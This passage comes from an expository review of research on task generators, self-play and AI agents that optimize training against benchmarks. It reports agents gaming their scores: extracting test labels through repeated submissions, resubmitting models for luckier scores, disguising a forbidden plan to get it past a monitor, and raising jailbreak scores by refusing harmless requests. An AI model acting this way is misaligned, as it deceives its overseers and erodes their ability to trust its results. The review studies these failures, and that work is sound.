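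In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random selection. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, an agent seldom gets a high return by chance, so the highest return on record stays low and the estimate misses most of the regret. The outer loop therefore selected ordinary levels more often, since their highest recorded returns were higher, and ACCEL's edits filled the store with copies of them. ACCEL's more powerful search made the result worse because it was optimizing a biased proxy. The same method succeeded when it used the exact score.

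### Learnability and disposition

None of these studies tested learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues list it among the approaches still to be studied. The formula gives a reason to doubt that it would work. A mouse that reliably runs to the corner never reaches cheese off its route, so its solve rate $p$ on such a level is 0, and so is $p(1-p)$. True regret on that level is close to its maximum. Sampling for Learnability would therefore discard the level the mouse most needs to train on, as if it were impossible.

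Early in training, when the mouse still wanders and sometimes finds the cheese by accident, the same level might score well. The outcome could depend on whether the agent trains on enough of these levels before its habit becomes fixed. With true regret, the order matters less, because the score stays high as long as the agent has the wrong goal. A developer who picks tasks by solve rate would face the same problem with an agent that consistently forces tests to pass. Tasks on which that habit always fails would show a solve rate of 0% and look too hard.

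### From mazes to language models

In these worlds, researchers can change one thing and hold everything else fixed. The Keys and Chests runs with exact and estimated scores used the same levels, network design and training method, so the difference in the learned goal must come from the score. The experimenters could also repeat each run with several random seeds and vary the share of distinguishing levels over four orders of magnitude, which is seldom practical with a large model.

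The agents, however, are small networks that start with no knowledge and learn everything about goals from the levels. A language model has learned a great deal from text about what people want before its first training task. That might help it infer that the goal is the cheese and not the corner, or it might supply proxy goals that no designer thought of. The thresholds of 1% and 10% therefore don't transfer to language models. The share of situations in a real training set that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy is also unknown, because measuring it requires knowing which wrong goal to look for.

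Selecting tasks also takes less time in mazes than in coding. Rutherford and colleagues could run an agent on 5,000 levels every 50 rounds because simulating a maze takes almost no compute. An attempt at a coding task can take hours, so a developer has to estimate solve rates from fewer attempts, which makes the estimates noisier.

The largest gap concerns the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable signal for the intended goal on the rare levels where the two goals differ, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases. In a coding environment, the tasks where the goals differ would include those where one of the project's tests is wrong. If the grader uses those same tests, an agent that breaks a correct function to pass them receives the full reward. Its measured regret is then zero, so an outer loop that searches for high regret will never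 select the task.

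## Experiments with language models that write training tasks

The outer loop in a maze experiment picks from levels that a simple program generated. A language model can write the tasks instead, and developers can train it to write better ones by using the selection score as its reward. This model, the task generator, writes a batch of tasks, a program discards those that don't run, and the solver attempts each remaining task several times. The generator gets the most reward for tasks that the solver solves sometimes but not always. In most systems the solver also trains on the tasks, and the next round starts with the improved solver.

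Experiments with task-writing models can measure the share of tasks that have the desired solve rate, or whether training on the tasks improves a solver's score on a held-out test. The first measure is only a proxy, and it can rise while the solver learns nothing.

### A classifier in place of the solver

Attempting every candidate software task repeatedly takes a lot of time and computing. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) present PROPEL, a method that replaces most of those attempts with a prediction.

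First, the untrained generator writes a pool of tasks and the solver attempts each one eight times. A task counts as useful if the solver succeeds in one, two or three of the eight attempts, a range that Wolf and colleagues based on work by Wei and colleagues. A frozen copy of the generator then processes each task, and a small classifier, called a probe, learns to recognize the useful tasks from the copy's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes the text). The solver doesn't run during reinforcement learning. Instead, the frozen copy processes every new task and the probe's score becomes the generator's reward. Invalid tasks receive a reward of −0.2.

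Because the copy is frozen, the generator can't directly change the activations that the probe reads, and can raise its reward only by changing the text of the task. It can still learn to write text that the probe misclassifies, and the probes make many errors. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on useful tasks and on other tasks, was between 59% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

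Wolf and colleagues then ran the real solver on newly generated tasks, so the shares below don't depend on the probe's opinion.

| Tasks | Solver | In the band before training | In the band after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python functions | Qwen2.5-3B | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Python functions | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 27.9% |
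| Bugs in unfamiliar repositories | Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8% | 19.6% |

In the function tasks, the generator writes a short Python function, ten inputs and a hint. The solver sees the hint and the results for five of the inputs, and must write a function that gives the right results for the other five. The mathematics figures include only problems on which two stronger models, with two attempts each, gave the same answer all four times.

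Part of the improvement on functions came from writing fewer broken tasks. With the smaller solver, the share of valid tasks rose from 67% to 91%. Among valid tasks alone, the share in the band rose from about 15% to 22% with the smaller solver and from about 8% to 14% with the larger one.

Wolf and colleagues also trained a function generator with the solver's actual results as the reward. It reached a share of 14.0% after 53,664 solver attempts, whereas PROPEL reached 20.0% with 22,592 attempts, all made in advance. The imperfect prediction therefore worked better as a reward than the measurement it predicts, possibly because eight attempts give a noisy yes or no, while the probe gives every task a graded score that is always the same for the same text.

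### Bugs that nobody fixed

For the software tasks, the generator plants a bug in a real repository and the solver gets three attempts to repair it. Technical errors made some attempts unusable, so Wolf and colleagues counted only bugs with at least two usable attempts. A bug is in the band if some of its usable attempts succeed and others fail.

| Generator and repositories | All attempts succeed | Some succeed | None succeed |
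| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, repositories used in training | 61.4% | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| Trained, repositories used in training | 18.4% | 26.6% | 54.9% |
| Untrained, unfamiliar repositories | 72.1% | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| Trained, unfamiliar repositories | 19.6% | 19.6% | 60.8% |

The largest change was a shift from bugs that were too easy to bugs that the solver never fixed. The probe learns to separate useful tasks from all others, so it puts trivial and impossible tasks in the same class. The generator is therefore not penalized for replacing trivial tasks with impossible ones.

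The training curve fits this reading. The average reward rose from 0.04 to 0.35, while the share of valid bugs rose from 32% to 79%. If valid bugs had earned about 0.5 throughout, the increase in valid bugs alone would have raised the average from 0.03 to 0.35. Nearly all the increase in reward could therefore have come from the model learning to plant bugs that pass the validity checks.

Three attempts are also too few to tell a hard bug from an impossible one. A solver that has a 20% chance of fixing a bug will fail all three attempts 51% of the time, so some of the bugs in the last column are learnable. Even a bug that the solver fixes 90% of the time has a 27% chance of landing in the band.

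The doubling on unfamiliar repositories comes from a single training run and is based on 6 of 61 bugs before training and 29 of 148 after. The difference of 9.8 percentage points has a standard error of about 5, so a 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 20 points. Bugs from the same repository tend to resemble each other, which makes the true uncertainty larger. The gain on the repositories used in training was only about one standard error. The results for functions are much more reliable because they come from several runs that differed little.

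### Collapse onto one topic

Before training, the most common topic made up 32% of the function tasks for the smaller solver. After training, 74% of the tasks were about sorting and order. For the larger solver, the share of the most common topic rose from 29% to 67%. Some narrowing is natural, since tasks of the right difficulty are a subset of all tasks, but the reward does not encourage variety. A penalty for moving away from the original model limited the collapse but also reduced the number of tasks in the band. When Wolf and colleagues weakened this penalty in the mathematics experiment, the generator collapsed completely.

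They tried to reduce the problem by training two probes and rewarding each task by the lower of the two scores, so a task had to satisfy both. The share of the most common topic fell from 67% to 54% for the larger solver, but only from 74% to 69% for the smaller one, which is well within the variation between runs. The shares of tasks in the band also fell, from 12.6% to 9.8% and from 20.0% to 17.3% respectively. The remedy worked better on wording. Phrase repetition went back to about its original level, so a developer who checked only for repeated text would have concluded that variety had returned.

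Another repair did better in a first test with one run. Wolf and colleagues trained a second probe to reject valid tasks that the first had scored highly but that were outside the band, and again used the lower of the two scores. The most common topic then made up 32% of tasks, the same share as before training, and 15.3% of tasks were in the band. When they used the second probe alone, the generator exploited a different weakness, and almost all its valid tasks were easy text-manipulation exercises. The solver got 89% of the generated tasks right in all eight attempts, and only 1.8% were in the band.

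The solve rate leaves out other qualities besides variety. In one task that Wolf and colleagues give as an example of success, the function sorts a list, computes running totals and returns the last one. The result is just the sum of the list, which the hint more or less gives away. The small solver succeeded in two of eight attempts, so the task counts as ideal. Practice on it may teach something, perhaps how to follow a roundabout description, but the solve rate doesn't show what.

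Wolf and colleagues do not report training a solver on the new tasks, so PROPEL shows that a generator can learn to produce more tasks of a chosen difficulty, but not whether a solver would learn more from them. A solver trained on the function tasks would mostly practise sorting. As it improved, the tasks would also become too easy to stay in the band, because the probe predicts the solve rate of one fixed solver, a limit that Wolf and colleagues acknowledge.

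### A solver that trains on its own bugs

Wei and colleagues did train the solver, in the self-play system that their analysis of the challenger-solver game describes.

As challenger, the model explores a repository, works out how to run its tests and writes a patch that introduces a bug. It writes a second patch that removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. The solver receives the repository with both patches in place. It also gets the second patch in reverse, which shows the tests that a repair has to satisfy, but no description of the bug. Before handing over the repository, the system deletes the project's change history so that the solver can't copy the original code.

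Automatic checks confirm that enough tests pass in the original code, that enough fail after the bug is added, and that the second patch hides some of those failures. Another check restores each changed file separately and requires at least one failing test to pass again, which stops the challenger from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. When the solver fails, its broken repair becomes a new bug for another attempt, and these bugs resemble the mistakes programmers make.

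Wei and colleagues started from a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the 731 issues of SWE-Bench Pro. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified was around 2 points, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance. The model also stayed ahead of a second model trained with the same settings on issue descriptions and tests from human sources.

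Despite their faults, these benchmarks test the target more directly than the share of tasks in a band does. Their issues come from people and are described in ordinary language, and the solver never saw such descriptions during self-play. The results concern only capability.

In other versions of the experiment, a model that trained only as challenger got worse at repairing software, and one that trained only as solver, on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play, improved less than one that trained in both roles. When told simply to produce bugs, the challenger mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a starting value to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. The solver learned more when the challenger had to delete substantial pieces of code, and most when the challenger could also undo past changes from the project's history. Much of the quality of the tasks therefore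 came from instructions that people had written.

### How little the solve rate added

In another version, Wei and colleagues removed the solve rate from the challenger's reward. The challenger earned +1 for a bug that passed the validity checks and −1 for one that didn't, however hard the bug was to repair. The solver learned almost as much, and Wei and colleagues describe the advantage of solve-rate feedback as slight and largely negligible.

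They suggest that a single noisy number gives the challenger too little information about what makes a bug hard. Their reward formula supports this. The expected reward peaks at 0.37 when the solve rate is 26%, and it is still about 0.24 at a solve rate of 15% and 0.25 at 40%. But the reward for a single bug with the ideal solve rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The challenger would need on the order of a hundred bugs of each kind to detect the difference, and it would still have to work out which features of the bugs caused it. An invalid bug always earns −1, so the signal about validity is much clearer.

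This also limits what the experiment can show about the risks of self-play. If the challenger hardly responded to the solve rate within 150 training steps, it had little chance to discover ways to control that rate, such as writing tests that fail at random. Measuring the solve rate more precisely, with more attempts or a probe, might make it more useful but also easier to exploit.

In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite. Their models learn to call tools, which means choosing a function from a menu and filling in its arguments. The generator writes a user's request, a menu and the correct call. It gets the full difficulty reward if the solver's answer matches that call in 25% to 75% of eight attempts, and less otherwise. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score on five existing benchmarks rose from 24.9 to 47.8, but only to 43.5 without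 the difficulty reward.

The two results differ less than they seem to. Even without the difficulty reward, Tool-R0 kept 18.7 of its 23.0 points of improvement, or about four fifths. The experiment also doesn't seem to have removed the system's other use of the solve rate, which is to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard and arrange them in that order before the solver trains. The benefit of the difficulty reward also depended on its shape. When Acikgoz and colleagues gave the full reward inside the range and none outside it, the average score was 44.1, barely better than with no difficulty reward.

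A generator may help mainly by supplying new tasks that suit the current solver, whether or not it gets a reward for difficulty. In Tool-R0, leaving the generator untrained lowered the score by 6.2 points. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared questions that change during training with a fixed set. In its system, a single model writes questions about long documents, answers them and judges the answers, and the reward for a question is highest when half the answers are correct. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 26.7 to 40.6, while training on a fixed set of questions from a stronger model raised it to 40.8. For a more capable 30-billion-parameter model, SPELL added 2.0 points and the fixed set added nothing. These results fit the idea that a fixed set is enough until the solver becomes too capable to learn from it, but they can't isolate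 the effect of adjusting difficulty, because the fixed questions were also written by a different model.

### Middling scores from generic tasks

The clearest case of a generator exploiting its difficulty score comes from Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*. They extended self-play to open-ended work such as long answers, summaries and plans, where no program can check the result. A challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. A frozen copy of the original model acts as judge. It reads the article and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The solver doesn't see the article and has to search for the information. The share of criteria that an answer meets is its score, and the challenger's difficulty reward is

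$$f(\bar g) = 1 - 2\,\lvert \bar g - \tfrac12 \rvert ,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average score of the solver's answers. The reward is 1 when the average is one half and falls to 0 at either extreme.

Normally, the judge also applies two quality gates: a task earns the difficulty reward only if it refers to things that the solver can identify and relates to the article. Kwan and colleagues removed these gates and trained Qwen3-8B again. The challenger drifted towards generic tasks that had nothing to do with the article but still led to moderate scores. For two rounds the solver did about as well as before on eight benchmarks of open-ended work. In the third round, although the tasks were still at the wanted difficulty, the solver's average fell to 37.4, compared with 43.1 with the gates and 37.7 for the model before any training.

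The formula suggests why generic tasks could do so much damage. The challenger gets its full reward when the average score is one half, even if every answer has the same score. For example, if a generic task has four criteria and every answer meets exactly two, the rubric gives Group Relative Policy Optimization no training signal. Only the smaller rewards for format, searching and length could still distinguish the answers. If every answer were simply right or wrong, an average of one half would mean that half the answers succeeded, which would give training plenty to compare. In general, scores between 0 and 1 with average $\bar g$ have a variance of at most $\bar g(1-\bar g)$, reached only if every score is 0 or 1. Basing the reward on variance would give the challenger nothing for the four-criteria task, although it would still encourage random grading.

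The same experiments show the solver exploiting its grader. The judge tends to give long answers higher scores, and SCOPE normally reduces the score of answers beyond a certain length. Without that penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers and shortened its reasoning to make room for them. Its benchmark average fell to 32.8. A rubric limits this bias but doesn't remove it. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine judging models on 50 comparisons designed to reveal the bias. The models chose correctly in 24% to 62% of cases without a rubric and in 66% to 82% with one.

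Other results from SCOPE favour adjusting the tasks to the solver. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training the challenger after the first round, the solver's average rubric score rose to 0.71 and its benchmark average rose by only 0.8 points over the next two rounds. When the challenger kept learning, rubric scores stayed near 0.5 and the benchmark average rose by 3.4 points. So in SCOPE, keeping scores near 0.5 accompanied faster learning with the gates in place, but a collapse without them.

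Another language model graded the open-ended benchmarks, so some of the measured improvement could reflect stylistic preferences that the two judges share. The full system also raised Qwen3-8B's score from 54.0 to 61.8 on seven benchmarks of short factual questions, where style should matter less.

### Failures without a measured effect

The collapse in PROPEL and the generic tasks in SCOPE were both measured, but only SCOPE shows that the generator's exploit harmed a solver. Several other weaknesses have a plausible mechanism but no comparable measurement.

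SPELL penalizes questions that the model can answer without the documents, because they wouldn't teach it to read the documents. A less obvious weakness is in how the model learns to judge answers. It votes eight times on whether an answer matches the reference answer, and each vote is rewarded for agreeing with the majority, so a judge that accepted everything would get the full reward. Yang and colleagues partly counter this by training the judge mostly on cases where the majority agrees with a simple text-matching rule. But an answer counts as correct if either the rule or the judge accepts it, so the rule can't overturn a judge that is too lenient. SPELL's gains on outside benchmarks suggest that any drift toward leniency was not severe enough to cancel the learning.

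Tool-R0's solve rate measures agreement with an answer that the generator wrote. Its checks confirm that the tool exists, that the call includes all the required arguments and that the values appear in the request. A wrong answer can pass these checks. If the solver makes the same mistake as the generator half the time, the task gets the full difficulty reward and teaches the solver the mistake. A later filter keeps only tasks on which the solver's answers consistently match the generator's, but the two models start from the same weights, so they may share the error. The benchmark gains again put a limit on how much damage such errors could have done, but they don't show how often the errors occur.

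Yu and colleagues argue that task generators drift towards narrow topics and material the solver has already mastered, so solve rates look healthy while learning slows. Their position paper supports this claim mostly with other people's work. Their own measurement covers generators not yet trained with a reward. They asked several models for 1,000 queries each and estimated how many distinct kinds the queries contained. Without examples, the most varied model produced the equivalent of about 12 kinds. When the prompts drew on a whole set of existing instructions, the estimate rose to about 29. A generator may thus be narrow before training begins, and training it for difficulty alone would not reward variety.

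A benchmark can reveal such problems only while it isn't used to guide training. In longer runs of Tool-R0, the smaller models' benchmark scores usually peaked around the third round and then levelled off or declined slightly. If a developer used those scores to decide when to stop training, the benchmark would no longer be a held-out test.

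## Experiments with AI agents that optimize against a benchmark

A developer who stops training when a benchmark score peaks bases only a few decisions on that benchmark, while an AI agent running the outer loop can base hundreds on it. In this loop, the agent reads the latest score, changes the training data, training method, instructions or environment, and keeps whatever raises the score. Several research groups had agents run the outer loop in 2026. The agents' logs record both how much the score rose and how the agents raised it.

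### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model well when the only available labels come from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer.

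The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy when trained on true labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time, a PGR of 0.23 means 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, shared its findings on a forum, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Each started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Agents without these directions soon converged on a few ideas. According to Anthropic's summary of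 the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these agents still reached almost three times the human PGR.

The agents never saw the test labels, but they could submit an unlimited number of predictions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to guide the search. The 0.97 score therefore includes some fitting to that particular test set, and the score alone doesn't show how much.

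### Raising the score without the teacher

The researchers had also built test problems in mathematics and programming, where the student judges whether a proposed solution is correct. They had tried to remove shortcuts, for example by balancing right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, but the agents found others. In mathematics, agents exploited the fact that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In programming, one agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models were more often right. Agents also wrote tests and ran the programs to determine the labels. None of these shortcuts requires a teacher, so a high PGR obtained through them is not progress on weak-to-strong supervision.

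The agents also extracted labels from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions twice, changing only one prediction, and the higher score revealed the right answer for that example. On a test with 1,000 examples and a gap of 10 percentage points between the teacher and the fully trained student, one more correct answer would raise the PGR by 0.01, which is easy to see because the other predictions stay the same. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. If they already had half of those right, the gain would be only about 0.025, but with unlimited submissions they could extract every label this way.

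Some agents trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the highest-scoring one, and used it to train the next generation. This exploits a selection effect, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

Limiting submissions helped little. The tricks disappeared only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so the 0.97 doesn't come from a known trick.

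### New data and a production model

To test whether the agents' methods only fit the chat data, the researchers applied two of them to mathematics and programming, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where the best human-tuned method reached about half that. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in programming. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for programs.

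This is better evidence than the original score because the agents developed both methods without feedback from those tasks. A harder test set within the same task would have been a weaker check, because ideas that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also worked on the harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside. Those problems evidently contained the same patterns.

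The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the research report, it had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The researchers therefore seem not to have tested the method with a PGR of 0.97 on the production system.

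The method that failed treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence. It measures which of two answers the untrained student favours and by how much, combines that preference with the teacher's label to estimate the true label, trains the student on the estimates, and repeats. On the production data, the student's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured these preferences too crudely, because they looked only at the model's immediate choice between "A" and "B". The method's large gain on the benchmark didn't automatically carry over to the production data, but one failed trial isn't enough to tell whether the method depends on the small models it was developed on.

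### Safety benchmarks in place of dispositions

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents optimize scores meant to measure a model's dispositions rather than a capability such as prediction accuracy. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour and, for each, a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores.

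Three to five benchmarks, or separate parts of benchmarks, made up the score for each failure. For benchmark $b$, the headroom closed is

$$h_b = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}},$$

so 1 means perfect behaviour on that benchmark. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these values. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the headroom on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 0.43, while the ordinary average is 0.63. If it makes no progress on one of them, the whole score is zero.

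The evaluator also ran a benchmark that the agents never saw. The table gives the agents' best result on the optimized benchmarks and describes the withheld one.

| Failure | Behaviour | Withheld benchmark | Headroom closed on optimized benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | False premises, with repeated pushback | 26% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises | 67% |
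| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | The same attack on an agent with tools | 79% |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | Other games from an optimized benchmark | 41% |
| Deception | Contradicting its own stated belief under pressure | New incentives to deceive | 82% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against sources | 40% |
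| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Scenes with two people, new occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Another regulation from an optimized benchmark | 57% |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Reward against ethics in text adventures | 96% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions | 39% |

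For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the optimized benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. The gains on the withheld benchmarks persisted when the researchers applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Some of the withheld benchmarks test more than others. The one for prompt injection uses a new setting, an agent with tools, whereas those for power seeking and privacy reuse a benchmark that the agents had already optimized, with different games or a different regulation. The 96% result for reward hacking is weak evidence about a coding agent that can edit its own tests, because it comes from a 2-billion-parameter model on short questions and staged tasks.

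For the larger models and a further audit, the researchers used whichever of the three leading methods scored best on the withheld benchmark, so they call the benchmark a validation set for that choice. Choosing among three methods can inflate a result only slightly, and the choice doesn't affect the comparison on the original small models.

### Why one benchmark was too few

Much of the success seems to have come from optimizing against several benchmarks together. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the figures were 2.0% and −11.9%. In a larger experiment with jailbreaks, three teams each optimized against a different benchmark. All three improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on the tests they hadn't optimized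 against was within 0.03 of zero.

A model can also score well on jailbreak benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind. On one such benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. On another, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Some of the failing models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. Detecting such a model requires a test in which refusing is the wrong answer, because a second jailbreak benchmark would have the same flaw.

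The checks on general ability were looser. A method failed only if its score in general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following fell by clearly more than chance could explain. With 200 instruction-following prompts, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every method passed. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten methods suggests a real decline. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

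### Auditing with invented conversations

The strongest check used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a situation likely to provoke the misbehaviour and converses with the model under test. A judging model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). The researchers ran conversations of one, three and five turns. Models trained with the agents' methods received better ratings than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length, and no one had used these ratings to choose a method.

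For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from different places in the ranking.

| Rank by benchmark score | Petri rating for deception | Petri rating for prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking, with little or none from the middle to the top. A bottom-ranked method for deception had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model worse under audit. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish a real plateau from slow further progress.

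The size of the gain also depended on how it was measured. On deception, the winner closed 82% of the headroom on the benchmarks, but the Petri audit rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the distance to the best possible rating. On prompt injection, the winner closed 79% of the headroom on the benchmarks and 86% in the audit. The scales aren't equivalent, since Petri counts the worst moment of a conversation, but the benchmarks plainly showed more improvement on deception than the audit did.

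The same risk appeared with sycophancy. In an extra run, the researchers accepted only proposals that a judging model rated as surprising given earlier work. The winning method scored higher than the original winner on the optimized benchmarks, but under Petri it did worse than the original winner and barely better than the untrained model.

Petri is itself a proxy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so a blind spot in that model could affect the choice of situations as well as the ratings. Evaluation awareness may also distort the ratings.

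### When the audit becomes the score

In further experiments, twelve agents spent a week optimizing a 32-billion-parameter model against Petri, with ten failures combined into one score. The best submission that met every requirement scored 21.6. The highest-scoring submission overall reached 48.0 but failed the check that limits refusals of harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed that check. The best permitted submission passed it with no margin, because the lower end of its confidence interval equalled the highest value allowed.

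A search for the highest score tends to exploit whichever constraint is easiest to exploit. Here the researchers had expected excessive refusals and measured them, but they had no comparable limit on side effects that they didn't measure.

In the most ambitious run, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model by one published index. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had roughly 2,400 examples, and the model trained on it scored 65% on the Petri measure, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. That is notably close for a method that used so few resources. But the agent chose the data using the same measure, so the 65% has the same weakness as a PGR obtained with unlimited submissions. The figure also covers only the ten failures, and Chen and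 colleagues caution against treating it as a measure of overall alignment.

### Human ideas and cheating agents

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

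The contest was uneven because the researchers submitted a written idea and never saw a score, while the agents revised theirs over roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also note that the best of 150 noisy scores overstates how well a method works. For these reasons, they don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply promising methods in quantities people can't match. In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 teams of agents started from a researcher's idea and 30 others chose their own. The two groups did about equally well.

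In this study, an agent submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and the evaluator returned only overall scores, so agents could not extract labels the way the April agents had. A monitoring model also had to approve each method's code before training. A second review, after the runs, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted essentially the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

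The 2.4% rate includes only detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases, so the reviewer may overlook the same things as the agent. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or overfit the withheld data.

### What a withheld benchmark rules out

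A withheld benchmark removes the part of a gain that belongs only to the optimized one. It can't remove an error that both contain. Write the optimized score $S$ and the withheld score $H$ as

$$S = T + c + u, \qquad H = T + c + v,$$

where $T$ is the target, $c$ is an error common to both tests, and $u$ and $v$ are errors peculiar to each. Suppose all four are independent and normal with mean 0, $T$ and $c$ have variance 1, and $u$ has variance 2. If a method scores $S=4$, on average 1 point of that is real, 1 comes from the common error and 2 from the peculiar one. The withheld score then averages 2. It correctly reveals that half the apparent gain was spurious, yet it's still twice the real improvement.

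The size of $c$ depends on what the two tests have in common. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, separates new inputs from new evaluators. New questions can expose memorized answers, and a new judging model can expose a phrase that the original judge always favors, but neither change alone can expose both. A withheld test with both new questions and a different kind of grader guards against more, though two judging models may still both favor long answers.

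A test also becomes less independent with use, since even a total score gives some information about the test to whoever adjusts the search. Wahi recommends a final test set that nobody uses until development ends.

When the target is a disposition, the largest gap between proxy and target is often in situations that neither the optimized nor the withheld tests include. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they note that some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days. A new failure may have no benchmark. Splitting existing tests into optimized and withheld sets can't cover these cases.

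### Optimizers that rewrite an agent's harness

The same questions arise when the optimizer changes the model's harness (the instructions, tools and control code around the model) instead of its weights. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested three such optimizers on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

Each optimizer began with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, and had 200 attempts to improve it on 12 hard tasks. The researchers tested the resulting agents on those tasks plus ten new ones, then gave each optimizer another 200 attempts on all 22. GEPA rewrote the agent's prompt in response to its failures. Meta Harness had a coding agent edit the control code. RELAI-VCL could change either, and it rejected any edit that broke a task the agent could already do.

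Every test ran each task twice, so the published percentages convert into counts. The middle column shows the totals minus the results on the first 12 tasks.

| Agent | First 12 tasks after round one (of 24) | Ten new tasks before round two (of 20) | All 22 tasks after round two (of 44) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unoptimized | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 26 |
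| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 34 |

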